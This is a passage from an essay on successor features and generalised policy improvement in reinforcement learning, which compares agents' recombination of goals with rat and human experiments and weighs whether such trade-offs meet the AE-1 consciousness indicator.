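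The tests were also easier than "unseen dynamics" might suggest. The agent received the true reward weights and the true dynamics weights, so it didn't have to discover that the ground had become more slippery. All the success probabilities lay within the training range, and the only penalty outside it was 0.01. The walls and exits never moved. In a further test, the agent had to estimate both sets of weights from experience, and its returns over the first 50 steps rose quickly in every new environment. The universal network adapted in only some of them. So the agent can identify a familiar kind of change, but its transition features could still fail to represent a rock in an unexpected place, just as the forager's features failed to represent salt.

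### An opponent as part of the surroundings

For an animal chased by a predator, the consequences of a move depend on what the predator does next. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended GPI to such cases with a pursuit game on a 5-by-5 grid. A robber and a police officer take turns moving as the robber tries to reach an exit and the officer tries to catch him. The features include the distance between the players, the robber's distance from each possible exit and a bonus for reaching it.

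Each stored score now depends on the robber's action a and the officer's reply b. The robber chooses

π(s) = the action a that maximises min_b min_i Q_i(s, a, b)

so he assumes the worst reply and goes by the lowest score among the stored policies i. The caution comes with a weaker guarantee. Amatya and colleagues describe the result as doing no worse than any stored policy, but their formula guarantees only the value of the worst one, minus the usual error term.

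Both players first trained with one exit, which was then moved three times. They practised for 2,000 episodes after each move. The next table shows how far their learned values were from those of an ordinary game-playing learner after 2,000 episodes on the same task.

| Distance of the new exit from the first | Successor features, before practice | Ordinary learner, before practice | Successor features, after practice | Policy reuse, after practice |
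|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4 cells | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 5 cells | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Successor features clearly improved the players' initial performance, especially when the exit moved only one cell. After practice, however, probabilistic policy reuse came closer to the reference values than successor features did. Those values are doubtful, because the ordinary learner's robber won from eight of nine starting positions, including some where the officer should have had the advantage.

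Changing the exit changed the reward but not the rules of movement. For the robber, though, the surroundings did change, because the officer also had a new exit to defend. The method handles this by assuming that the officer will always find the best reply. It didn't have to handle an officer who had unfamiliar habits or made exploitable mistakes. Amatya and colleagues also had to add the exit bonus and tune the weights to make the transfer work, because an early version with only the distance features failed.

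### Recomputing the consequences with a model

An agent can avoid stale totals by storing a model of the world that predicts the next state for each action. After hitting the rock once, a forager with such a model can delete the connection from L to A and plan again. It goes back to S, through the middle corridor and on to the melons, arriving on its fifth move instead of its 28th. The correction immediately changes every plan that would have used the blocked path, for any mixture of needs.

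Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, combined planning of this kind with successor features. Their method uses a model to compute the set of feature totals an agent can achieve from each state under all possible policies. It works backwards, combining each first action with every way of continuing. At S, the set includes (0.9, 0), (0.63, 0.63) and (0, 0.9), so the forager can find the melons when its needs are equal, without having practised going there. If the forager recomputes the set after the rockfall, the set no longer includes (0.9, 0). For any new weights, the forager then only has to pick the best remaining total.

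This flexibility takes a lot of computation. Brantley and colleagues note that an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Their practical version keeps only the most extreme totals in a limited number of directions. It worked on an 18-by-18 grid and on a simple task of driving a car up a hill, but it needed more directions when there were more features or when the agent couldn't observe its exact state. They don't expect the current version to scale to large, unknown environments.

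They also gave the agent an accurate model. An agent that learns its own model has to predict whole states, whereas successor features need only a few totals. The learned model's errors can also build up along a plan. If each predicted step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 50-step plan has about a 61% chance of being right throughout. On slippery ground, the forager couldn't be sure that one failed step meant a rock was in the way, because it might have slipped. When the world is stable, successor features avoid most of this work because the agent has already done the long calculation.

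### Two tests of novelty

Changing an agent's goal weights in a familiar world tests whether it can revalue consequences it already knows, while keeping the weights and changing the world tests whether it can work out that the consequences have changed. Experiments on people can separate these abilities by changing either the rewards or the transitions after training. The forager with three stored policies does perfectly on the first test for any mixture of hunger and thirst, but walks into the rock on the second. A satellite navigation system that finds a way round a closed road passes the second test, but if it only minimises travel time, it has no competing goals to weigh.

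Changing the world tests whether an agent can adapt only if the change affects which choice is best. With equal needs, the forager with three policies goes to the melons whether or not there is a rock in the left corridor. This is still the best choice after the rock appears, so the forager gets it right even though its successor features are now wrong about the berries. To test whether it can adapt, we would have to make it hungry enough to choose the berries when the corridor is clear.

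## People and rats facing new tasks and new needs

The forager could never learn to seek salt because none of its features measured it. Laboratory rats can taste salt, but their food contains so much of it that they almost never run short, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) points out. An experimenter can therefore give them a need they have never had and see whether their earlier learning helps them meet it.

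### A lever that signalled unpleasant salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, and then a tube released a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A sugar solution followed a second lever, which had a different sound, and nothing followed a third. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

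After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers injected two drugs that make a rat's body react as if it were short of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although salt this strong had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

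Later that day the rats received the salt solution again, and this time they made the face and tongue movements that rats normally make to sugar. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day they needed it.

### What a new weight explains

Changing the weights reproduces most of this. Suppose a rat has one feature for saltiness and one for sweetness. The salt lever predicts (1, 0), the sugar lever (0, 1) and the third lever (0, 0). With weights of (−1, 1), the levers are worth −1, 1 and 0. If the weight on salt rises to 1, the salt lever is immediately worth 1 and the other two keep their values. If the weight falls again, the salt lever's value falls with it. A rat that stored only the value −1 would have to taste the salt again to revise it. *Reward Bases* (2024),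 a modelling study of how brains might handle several kinds of reward, makes the same point about Dayan's successor representation.

Robinson and Berridge use a different model, which adds log κ to the lever's learned value, where κ represents the state of the brain's motivational circuits. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. When the rat needs salt, κ grows until the total is positive. But if κ raised the value of every cue, the third lever would have become attractive too, so κ must apply only to salt. A weight on a salt feature doesn't need this restriction, because the other levers' salt entries are 0.

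The source of the new weight is harder to explain. An agent can fit its weights to the rewards it receives, but these rats hadn't yet enjoyed any salt, and everything they had experienced pointed to a negative weight, so something in the body must have set the new one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) explains it with a drive function, which tracks how far the body is from its proper state. A drive function can turn a shortage of sodium into a positive weight on saltiness, provided that the brain already treats a salty taste as a sign of sodium. Although the need was new to these rats, they probably inherited that link from ancestors that had faced it, since wild animals often run short of salt.

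A new weight also doesn't explain why the rats chewed the lever. The liquid had always come whether or not they approached the lever, so approaching it and staying away have the same successor features for salt, and no weight can make one score higher than the other. The lever's new value must have worked through a separate tendency to approach signals of good things.

Robinson and Berridge think that such a signal was crucial. In earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not pursue actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. An agent that rescored its stored policies with the new weight would have pursued those actions immediately. In other experiments, salt-deprived rats immediately pressed more on a lever closely paired with salt, but that lever was both a signal for salt and a means of getting it. So rats can revalue a familiar cue when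 they have a need they have never had before, but it is less clear that they can rescore a whole course of action.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

An agent's successor features stay correct when its needs change but become wrong when a rock blocks the corridor. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this difference to test whether people store such predictions. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, one ending in a larger reward than the other, until they had learned which was better.

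In the second phase of each game, the sequences started from the middle picture. In eight games, the two final rewards were swapped. In another eight, the rewards stayed the same, but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending. Each of these changes made the previously worse starting picture the better one. In the remaining four games, nothing changed. People then rated which starting picture they preferred, without having seen either since the first phase.

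| How a person might value the starting pictures | After the rewards change | After the transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | No adjustment | No adjustment |
| Stored predictions of later pictures | Full adjustment | No adjustment |
| Planning with a model of each step | Full adjustment | Full adjustment |

The results matched none of the three rows. People's ratings shifted more when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had (t = 2.89, p < 0.01), but in both cases they shifted far more than when nothing had changed. People also took longer to answer after the transitions had changed.

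The second experiment replaced the pictures with rooms in a castle and had people choose their own way through. After excluding those who hadn't learned the task, Momennejad and colleagues had data from 88 people, who each made one test choice per condition. Their regression implies that the odds of switching to the newly better route were about 2.2 times as high after the rewards changed as after the transitions changed.

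Perhaps people plan in both cases but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Momennejad and colleagues had included a third condition that makes this explanation less likely. The transitions stayed the same, but a room that people previously had good reason to skip now held a large reward. This changed the best choice at a later step, and so changed the best first move. A planner that learns quickly about rewards should find this as easy as any other change of rewards, but people found it harder. Their odds of switching were about 1.9 times as high after the ordinary change of rewards as in the third condition, and the third condition didn't differ detectably from the change of transitions.

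Stored predictions would produce this mistake because they are based on the old choice at the later step, which is also why the forager undervalued the middle corridor. But many people avoided the mistake. The odds of switching in the third condition were still nearly 12 times as high as when nothing had changed.

Momennejad and colleagues could fit the results of both experiments only with a model that combined stored predictions and planning. They used a weighted average of the two for convenience, and suggest that people might instead correct their stored predictions by replaying memories between trials. The experiments are good evidence that people use something like a successor representation, though people clearly don't rely on it alone.

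### Old policies and new weights

A person who has learned several tasks could also compare their solutions, as GPI does. *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, by Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), tested this with a task of two successive choices whose outcomes had several features. People learned the task under some weights on those features and then faced new weights.

Such a task can distinguish kinds of learner if each kind would choose differently under the new weights. The screening game for *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) met this condition. It had four places, each with fixed amounts of three goods. Players trained under the weights (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 0), for which the first or the fourth place is always best. Suppose the weights now change to (1, 1, 1).

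| Place | Amounts of the three goods | Worth under (1, 1, 1) | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (100, 0, 0) | 100 | Nobody |
| Second | (30, 30, 160) | 220 | A planner with a full model |
| Third | (100, 100, 0) | 200 | A learner that extrapolates values |
| Fourth | (0, 100, 70) | 170 | A learner that reuses its best old policies |

The planner works out what all four places are worth. The learner that reuses policies compares only the first place with the fourth, because its stored policies never go anywhere else. The extrapolating learner, which resembles the universal value function approximator, has learned nothing about the third good because the third weight was 0 throughout training. A straight-line extrapolation gives the four places values of 100, 60, 200 and 100. A model-free learner that stores a separate value for each practised set of weights has no value stored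 for the new weights, so it has to guess.

Tomov and colleagues compared people with all four kinds of learner in three exploratory experiments and then in a large preregistered one, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance. The results favoured the reuse of old policies. In a 2019 preprint they called this "strong evidence", but in the published version they wrote only "evidence" and limited the conclusion to people who were able to learn the task. The restriction is sensible, since someone who never found the best policies for training can't reuse them, but it means that the result doesn't describe people in general. According to Hall-McMaster and colleagues, a minority of the participants behaved more like the extrapolating learner.

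### Choosing among cities in a scanner

Hall-McMaster and colleagues studied this question by scanning the brains of 38 participants as they collected three kinds of gem from four cities. Each trial began with the gems' prices, which were the weights and could be negative. Participants then chose a city, and their profit was the number of each gem there multiplied by its price, summed over the three kinds. The cities' contents stayed the same for a block of 68 trials and then changed.

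The training prices were the same as in the screening game, and again only two cities were ever the best choice. Each block started with 32 training trials, followed by 16 more training trials mixed with 20 test trials that had new prices and no feedback. The researchers chose the test prices so that one of the two neglected cities was always slightly better than the rest.

| Test prices | City 1 (best in training) | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 (best in training) |
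|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

People returned to one of the two old cities on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. They earned an average of 147 points per test trial. Random choices would have earned 77, perfect reuse of the old policies 165, and perfect planning 180. In this game, a person who always chose the better old city would therefore earn only about 8% less than with perfect planning, and could ignore half the options.

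The name GPI fits this strategy only loosely, because GPI also scores actions that no stored policy would take. In the gem game every city is one choice away, so an agent that had learned the features of all four would find the best one, just as the forager in M found the melons. Hall-McMaster and colleagues instead assume an agent that remembers only where its successful policies led. The game therefore tests whether people choose among whole stored solutions, and this test does not depend on the GPI theorem.

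People may also have followed simpler rules. One gem in each block had a price of 0 in all the training tasks, so people had little reason to remember how many each city had. Someone who planned carefully but ignored that gem would choose city 1, city 4, city 1 and city 3 in the four test tasks. A person who reuses old policies would make the same first three choices but differ in the fourth task, where people split evenly between city 3 and city 4. Hall-McMaster and colleagues noticed this split and suggest that some people extrapolated from similar prices, which leads to the same choices. Neither rule explains why people went to city 2 on 15% of test trials.

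The researchers accept that their design can't distinguish reusing policies from planning with a partial or imprecise model. After the scan, they asked people how many gems each city had held. People who remembered the neglected cities less accurately tended to reuse old policies more (a rank correlation of 0.49). They had chosen each of those cities only about three times per block during training, so they may have lacked the information to plan. Each trial also involved only one choice, which makes successor features the same as ordinary features, so the game doesn't test predictions over several steps.

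### Predictions about the brain

Hall-McMaster and colleagues predicted that, on new tasks, the brain would reactivate successful old policies, reactivate them more strongly than other options, and represent the features those policies lead to. To test the first two predictions, they trained a statistical decoder to identify from brain activity which city a person was seeing during feedback. They then applied the decoder to the test trials, where chance level was 25% for each of the four cities.

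The researchers had expected to find the old policies in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that other studies link to choosing actions by context. The decoder's evidence for the better old city was slightly above chance there, at 25.9%, and clearer in the occipitotemporal cortex, a visual area, at 28.1%. In both areas, it was significantly stronger than the evidence for the city that was actually best.

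In the visual area, the signal was already present when the four cities appeared. Because the scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity by several seconds, people must have started to bring the old cities to mind beforehand. People with a stronger signal there reused the better old policy more often (correlation 0.45). The prefrontal signal had no detectable link with reuse. It also disappeared when the researchers left out the trials on which people chose the decoded city, so it may have reflected the decision rather than the options people were considering.

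The third prediction failed. The researchers looked for the gem numbers of the old cities in four brain areas and found no reliable evidence of them in any. These areas included the orbitofrontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe, which many researchers associate with predictions of future states. The highest average was 8.7%, compared with 8.3% for chance.

The scans may have missed the features because researchers had trained the decoder for numbers on a separate memory task, where the brain may have represented them differently. People could also have worked out each answer once and then remembered it, since every test task came up five times per block without feedback. But an agent scores old solutions by multiplying their features by the new weights, so without evidence of the features, the scans support the reuse of old solutions much better than they support any particular way of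 scoring them.

### Better options that people miss

In these experiments, people weighed gains against losses under prices they had never seen. They usually chose well but often passed over a slightly better option. We don't conclude from this that they lack flexible goals. So when an artificial agent overlooks a better option it has rarely or never tried, that mistake alone doesn't show that it is inflexible. The forager that goes to the berries when it could have had the melons makes a similar kind of mistake, though it loses 29% of the best return, compared with 8% for perfect reuse in the gem game.

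People can do more than reuse policies, even when they make mistakes similar to those of an agent that only reuses them. Some of the evidence comes from the same experiments. After the transitions between states changed, Momennejad and colleagues' participants often switched to the better route without walking it first. They also took longer to choose, as we would expect if they were planning. An agent with only stored successor features would have kept to the old route.

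People also recombine what they have learned about how things change, not just what they have learned to do. *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization* (2024) found that participants extracted abstract patterns from sequences and applied them in new situations. A successor-feature model couldn't reproduce the main effects. That model had no built-in way to transfer knowledge, so its failure doesn't count against every successor-feature agent, but it does suggest that people do more than reuse policies.

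People also take on new goals easily. The players in the gem game had never wanted triangular gems before the experiment. After only a short explanation of the prices, they pursued these gems and kept track of a quantity they had never needed to measure. The forager would have needed a new feature, and new successor features for every stored policy, to do the same.

A fair comparison would therefore test what an agent does when reusing old solutions loses more reward. The best city in the gem game was worth only 10 or 20 points more than the better old one, and Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that people might have considered all four cities more evenly if the difference had been larger. Other research has found that people plan more when accuracy earns larger rewards. A forager that has only the two seekers and GPI would still walk past the melons if it became a hundred times hungrier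 and thirstier, because every score would rise a hundredfold.

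## Do the cases show trade-offs that extend to novel circumstances?

A forager may have to weigh hunger against thirst in a proportion it has never met, even when nothing else about its situation is new. The experiments on recombined behaviour also differ in what was new to the agent, so the table sorts them on that basis. "Fixed beforehand" covers anything that designers, earlier training or evolution had already determined.

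| What was new | Cases that tested it | Fixed beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on familiar features | The arm; the three-dimensional room; the gem game; rats suddenly in need of salt | Surroundings and features; for the rats, probably also the link between a salty taste and the need | The arm reached for untrained targets at once; the room agent avoided objects that had become harmful; people usually chose the better old city; the rats went to the salt lever |
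| Combinations of familiar states | Objects at random spots in the three-dimensional room; a bodily level stuck at 20; rats in a warm or cold tunnel | Kinds of object, bodily needs, kinds of drink | The room agent coped with changing layouts; separate modules kept the other needs in balance; the rats' drinking followed a predictable pattern |
| A goal outside the features | Hats and balloons whose training rewards were always equal; the forager's warm rock | The list of features | Merging two objects did mild harm overall; the forager ignored the rock |
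| Dynamics | A grid with new chances of slipping; people whose routes changed; the forager's blocked corridor | Walls and exits in the grid; the pictures or rooms that people saw | With a description of the slipping, the agent knew the best action in 93.6% of states; people often switched routes; the forager walked into the rock |
| A trade-off that is not a weighted sum | Nutrients that become harmful in excess; collecting one type of item before another | Stored behaviours and the formula for the reward | Keyboard agents succeeded after training a new controller |

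The evidence for GPI is strongest in the top row, where rescoring known consequences was enough. The successes in the second row came mostly from neural networks that treat similar images alike, or from modules that each handle one need. Evidence for the third row is thin because the three-dimensional room contained no object that the training rewards had ignored. The warm rock example is a calculation, not an experimental result. In the bottom row, every success came after new learning on the task itself.

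One could make a good argument from this that the agents' trade-offs extend to novel circumstances, that the agents only interpolate, or that novelty is the wrong thing to ask for.

### The case that the demand is met

Suppose the forager stands in M with only its two stored seekers, and let f again be the weight on food and 1 − f the weight on water. Going on to the melons scores 0.7 for any f. Turning back scores the larger of 0.81f and 0.81(1 − f). The forager therefore goes on whenever f lies between about 0.14 and 0.86, which is 73% of all mixtures. In all these cases it does something that neither seeker would do there, and its choice is the best available.

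Barreto and colleagues' option keyboard combines skills through the rewards behind them rather than through the movements themselves. A robot might know two ways to grasp an object, and a blend of the two movements might fail to grasp anything. Combining the rewards preserves the purpose that both skills serve. The resulting behaviour may include actions that none of the stored skills would take in that situation, so in general no way of switching between the skills could reproduce it.

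The GPI guarantee also holds for any weights, however strange. Nobody can promise as much for a rat.

The forager's fixed features may not count against it, because an animal's bodily needs may be fixed too. The rats that suddenly wanted salt could already taste it, and they had probably inherited the link between that taste and the need. If a rat lacked a vitamin that it could neither taste nor smell, we wouldn't call the rat inflexible for failing to seek it out. Butlin and colleagues illustrate AE-1 with an animal balancing a short list of bodily drives, which may also be fixed. They also report the hallmarks of consciousness that Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed for living organisms. One is a flexible value system, and its description includes revaluing things and weighing needs, but not acquiring new needs.

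The agent has part of what psychologists call *goal-directed* behaviour, as opposed to habit. A goal-directed animal can learn what an outcome is worth separately from which actions lead to it, and then combine the two. A forager with successor features can likewise change its weights without relearning where the berries are.

The argument is convincing for the top row of the table but much less so for the others. The comparison with animals is also limited, because people can adopt new goals even though their bodily needs may be fixed. Players in the gem game, for example, began collecting triangular gems after a short explanation.

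### Three senses of interpolation

Interpolating means filling a gap between known points. Critics who say that a system "only interpolates" may be thinking of quite different known points.

They may mean that the new weights are a weighted average of the training weights. This is true of the forager with equal needs, whose weights are half of (1, 0) plus half of (0, 1). It is false of the arm, whose training tasks all put zero weight on the test distances. It is also false of the room agent when it had to avoid balls, because that task used a negative weight and no average of weights that are all zero or positive is negative. The same is true of the gem game, where the third gem had a price of 0 throughout training and a price of 1 or −1 in every test task.

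Extrapolating in weights doesn't imply that the movement was unusual, though, because a test target could lie between two targets the arm had practised.

Critics may instead mean that the agent stays within the span of its features. This is true by construction, because the agent scores actions by ψ·w and so always acts on some weighted sum of its features. When hats and balloons had different values that the features couldn't express, the agent acted on the nearest weighted sum available. No test result could have shown otherwise, so the objection describes the agent's design rather than a finding about its performance.

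The limit still matters, because a goal like warmth at the rock lies outside the span of the forager's features. But some version of it applies to any creature with finitely many senses, which can't value a difference it can't detect. The important question is whether an agent can add features when it needs them, and the forager can't. The forward-backward method learns a wide range of features before any task arrives, but it then keeps them fixed and blurs some detail.

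In its remaining sense, the objection is that the agent's behaviour can only be a mixture of what it has stored. This is partly true. In M, the forager does something new for 73% of mixtures. At S, it never takes the middle corridor, although the melons are the best choice for 40% of mixtures. GPI looks only one step past the stored policies, so it can build new behaviour from old one step at a time if each step is worthwhile by itself, but it cannot find a compromise that becomes worthwhile only after two unfamiliar steps.

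With a complete store, GPI reaches the melons from S, but only because the forager has already practised the route. How impressive recombination is therefore depends on who chose what to store, and for what purpose. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) leaves less of this choice to designers. Earlier work with the option keyboard relied on handcrafted behaviours. Here the agent derives them from its own successor representation, as a set of independent directions of behaviour, and the keyboard combines them. The quantitative analysis measures how quickly the combined behaviours spread an agent through its surroundings, which is useful for assessing exploration but doesn't test competing goals.

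### Novelty as a clue to mechanism

The reasons behind AE-1 suggest that novelty is irrelevant. According to Butlin and colleagues, flexible responses to competing goals matter because they may require a centralised system that compares different kinds of thing in a common currency. An animal that has already met every possible mixture of hunger and thirst still has to weigh them. If this weighing is what matters, it matters equally in familiar and new situations.

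Testing an animal in new circumstances is useful because we can't easily see how it reaches its decisions, and a new situation may separate real weighing from a fixed rule such as the parasitoid wasp's. With an artificial agent, we can often inspect the decision process directly. Butlin and colleagues prefer this approach in general, because developers can train AI systems to mimic human behaviour while the systems work in very different ways, which makes behavioural tests for consciousness unreliable in their view. A table that listed the best move for every mixture of needs would send the forager to all the right places without comparing anything, but we could distinguish it from ψ·w by reading the program.

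This argument seems closer to the original report than the demand for novelty does, both to me and to anyone who takes AE-1's rationale at face value.

However, it has an awkward consequence, because the forager with summed modules also puts food and water on one scale and takes the action with the highest total, yet in the three corridors it walks back and forth and starves. Butlin and colleagues cite this design as a way of handling competing drives. An ordinary Q-learner that cares only about berries also has a single scale.

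So a single scale can't be enough. The ordinary learner lacks separate information about food and water when it chooses, because its stored values have already merged the two. A better reading of the rationale is that the agent must compare separate quantities on one scale when it decides, at exchange rates that can change. Successor features meet this requirement, and so do summed modules with adjustable weights. The summed modules show that an agent can have a common scale and still make terrible trade-offs.

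### Is ψ·w a common currency?

*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* makes the notion of a common currency more exact by separating currencies that operate when an agent decides from those that operate when it learns. Williams adopts this distinction and adds that a currency needs both a shared scale for different kinds of thing and a mechanism that uses the scale to compare them. ψ·w meets both requirements when the forager decides, because the forager computes one number per action and takes the action with the largest.

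During learning, however, the forager updates ψ separately for each feature, so food and water are kept separate. The update uses the single number only to work out which action a policy would take next. If the agent has to fit its weights to rewards, the reward does serve as a currency for learning, but the environment provides it.

ψ·w is also a scale inside the agent, and not merely an observer's summary of its choices. Such summaries are cheap. Barreto and colleagues point out that for any policy at all, we can write down a reward that makes it the only optimal one: give 0 for the action the policy takes and a negative number for every other action. An agent that turned left at every junction would then count as a perfect maximiser. The forager's scores, by contrast, cause its choices, and if we change a weight we can predict which choices will change.

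Evidence of this kind is much harder to obtain for language models. The strongest that Williams finds is a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who located a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked its preferences among tasks. Pushing activity along that direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have passed over. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the same intervention had no effect in a larger model. A forager with seven states therefore has a clearer common currency than any language model so far. Few people would conclude that the forager is more likely to have feelings, which is a good reason to give a common currency little weight by itself.

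People may not have a common scale of value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that there is no universal scale, and that people compare options by more specific "covering values", which may reflect their goals or current state. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* examines choices between options whose value people know from experience and options whose value they know from a description. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* replies to critics who say that some routes to action bypass value, or that different psychological systems share no scale.

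The forager's scores resemble covering values in that they compare options only under the present weights. A score of 0.45 when it is hungry and the same score when it is thirsty needn't mean that it is equally well off. If the critics are right about people, conscious creatures don't need a universal currency. The lack of one would then be weak evidence against consciousness in an artificial system, and one of the two reasons behind AE-1 would be much weaker.

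### Who sets the weights

In the arm experiment, the environment supplied the weights. Similarly, if an experimenter announces that water now counts three times as much as food, the forager still compares the bush with the pool on one scale, but it is arguably only calculating with values the experimenter chose.

The researchers also gave the players in the gem game a price for every gem, though, and nobody would infer from this that the players couldn't weigh one goal against another. Supplying the weights doesn't make the comparison less real, but it does weaken the claim that the agent responds to its circumstances. When an animal is dehydrated, its own body makes water more important to it, whereas the agent relies on an experimenter to notice a change and enter new weights.

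An agent that fits its weights to rewards, as in the four rooms, works out more for itself. But it can learn what an object is worth only by collecting it, whereas the rats approached the salt lever before they had enjoyed any salt.

A designer could easily close this gap by giving the forager stocks of food and water and setting the weight on each to the fraction that is missing. With stocks at 0.2 and 0.6 of their full levels, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.4, and they would change whenever the forager ate or drank. If this line or two of code is all that separates a system with flexible goals from one without them, AE-1 is easy to satisfy.

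The designer would still have written the rule that sets the weights. Butlin and colleagues mention a textbook view that an agent isn't autonomous if its success depends on what its designer already knew about the task. By that standard, both the features and the rule count against the forager's autonomy. But the rat didn't choose its drives either, so it is less clear why they should count against the forager having a common currency.

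Some people would object that the rat, unlike the forager, has something at stake. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk, Butlin considers the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that pleasant and unpleasant experience requires. He replies that animals also have such experiences about external events, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes involved. If experience depends on those processes, the lack of a living body wouldn't rule it out.

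The option keyboard moves the choice of weights into the agent. In the foraging world, the controller observed how much of each nutrient the agent had and chose weights accordingly, so nobody had to tell the agent when it had eaten enough. This is much closer to the animal case, but the weights no longer represent what things are worth to the agent. On the map where the berries and the melons share a corridor, the controller chooses weights as if only food mattered, in order to reach a place with both food and water. The score that determines the next move therefore no longer measures how well that move serves the agent's needs.

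That measurement now happens in the controller. Barreto and colleagues treat the controller as the keyboard's player, which receives the discounted reward from each combined skill it plays. The controller compares reward totals in which food and water are already combined, so it never compares the two directly. It picks the weights from moment to moment, but the designers still set the underlying exchange rate between food and water when they write the reward formula.

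### From a common scale to feeling

Even if the forager's weights do follow its own stocks, Williams would treat its common currency as a marker of pleasant and unpleasant states, not as proof of them. The forager also lacks much of what his other criteria require.

A valenced state must have a sign, meaning that something inside the system distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant. In GPI, only the order of the scores affects behavior, so their signs make no difference. A forager whose three options score −1, −2 and −3 behaves just as it would if they scored 3, 2 and 1.

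The keyboard comes slightly closer. An option ends when the bonus for stopping exceeds the best total the agent expects from continuing, so the bonus acts as a threshold between continuing and stopping. Williams describes the motivational role of valence in similar terms, with pleasant states motivating more of the same and unpleasant ones motivating less. But he also expects valence to motivate actions directed at the experience itself, such as taking a painkiller without treating the injury. None of the experiments on recombined behaviour tested for such actions.

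Butlin's talk raises a further difficulty. On his account, a valenced experience evaluates something that is happening or that the subject imagines, and it motivates a fitting response, such as continuing, avoiding or approaching. He tentatively adds that it feeds into further thinking rather than causing action directly. The action values of a deep Q-network come at the end of the process of evaluation, so he finds them "more like feelings of motivation", and feeling motivated to do something does not by itself amount to feeling good or bad.

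The same seems true of ψ·w, since the forager computes its scores and takes the action with the highest one. The successor features do feed into further calculation, but they don't evaluate anything, because a prediction of 0.9 units of food is neither good nor bad until the forager applies the weights.

Butlin concludes that many apparently evaluative states in artificial systems are candidates for valenced experience. One of his examples is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that evaluates possible future positions and so affects which moves the program favours. By this standard, a forager that imagined the melons, scored them and used the score in making a plan would be a better candidate than one that acts on its scores at once. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of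 agency, but that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. GPI lets an agent revalue outcomes without searching ahead, so it provides only part of this capacity.

### Trade-offs in the Digital Consciousness Model

Another assessment, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), treats trade-offs and novelty separately. It combines 13 perspectives on consciousness in one statistical model. Experts judge how likely a system is to have each of 206 observable or nearly observable properties. The model uses their answers to estimate whether the system has each of 20 broader features, such as agency or intelligence, and then how probable consciousness is from each perspective.

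For "Motivational Trade-offs", one of the 206 items, experts consider whether the system can balance different motivations, such as food against safety, or accept a short-term loss for a longer-term benefit. The description doesn't include new circumstances. The forager could plausibly score well on this item, but part of the description would also fit an agent with fixed weights that walks past a small reward to reach a larger one.

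Shiller and colleagues' model counts adapting to unfamiliar situations as a separate feature, called flexibility. The perspective that relies most openly on trade-offs treats pleasant and unpleasant experience as central to consciousness, and flexibility isn't among its relevant features. Flexibility is moderately relevant to a perspective based on how closely a system's information processing resembles that of humans. Requiring trade-offs to extend to novel circumstances therefore combines two tests that the model counts separately. Evidence that an agent makes trade-offs would matter to different theories than evidence that it copes with novelty.

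### What AE-1 alone can support

An agent with successor features and changing needs satisfies both clauses of AE-1 as Butlin and colleagues wrote them, even if it passes no test of novelty. They hold that flexible responses to competing goals raise the probability of consciousness more than agency alone does. On their assumptions, the forager is therefore a somewhat better candidate for consciousness than a learner with a single fixed goal.

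It may still be a very poor one. Butlin and colleagues don't claim that any single indicator is sufficient, and the forager lacks two others on their list. It has no workspace that makes information available to many specialised modules, and no process that checks which of its perceptions are reliable. They suggest that agency may matter most in systems that also integrate information and learn flexibly. AE-1 alone can't establish that an agent feels anything, or that it could take on a new need or cope with a changed world. An agent that failed to adapt in either of those ways could still have AE-1.

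### An experiment with richer and poorer melons

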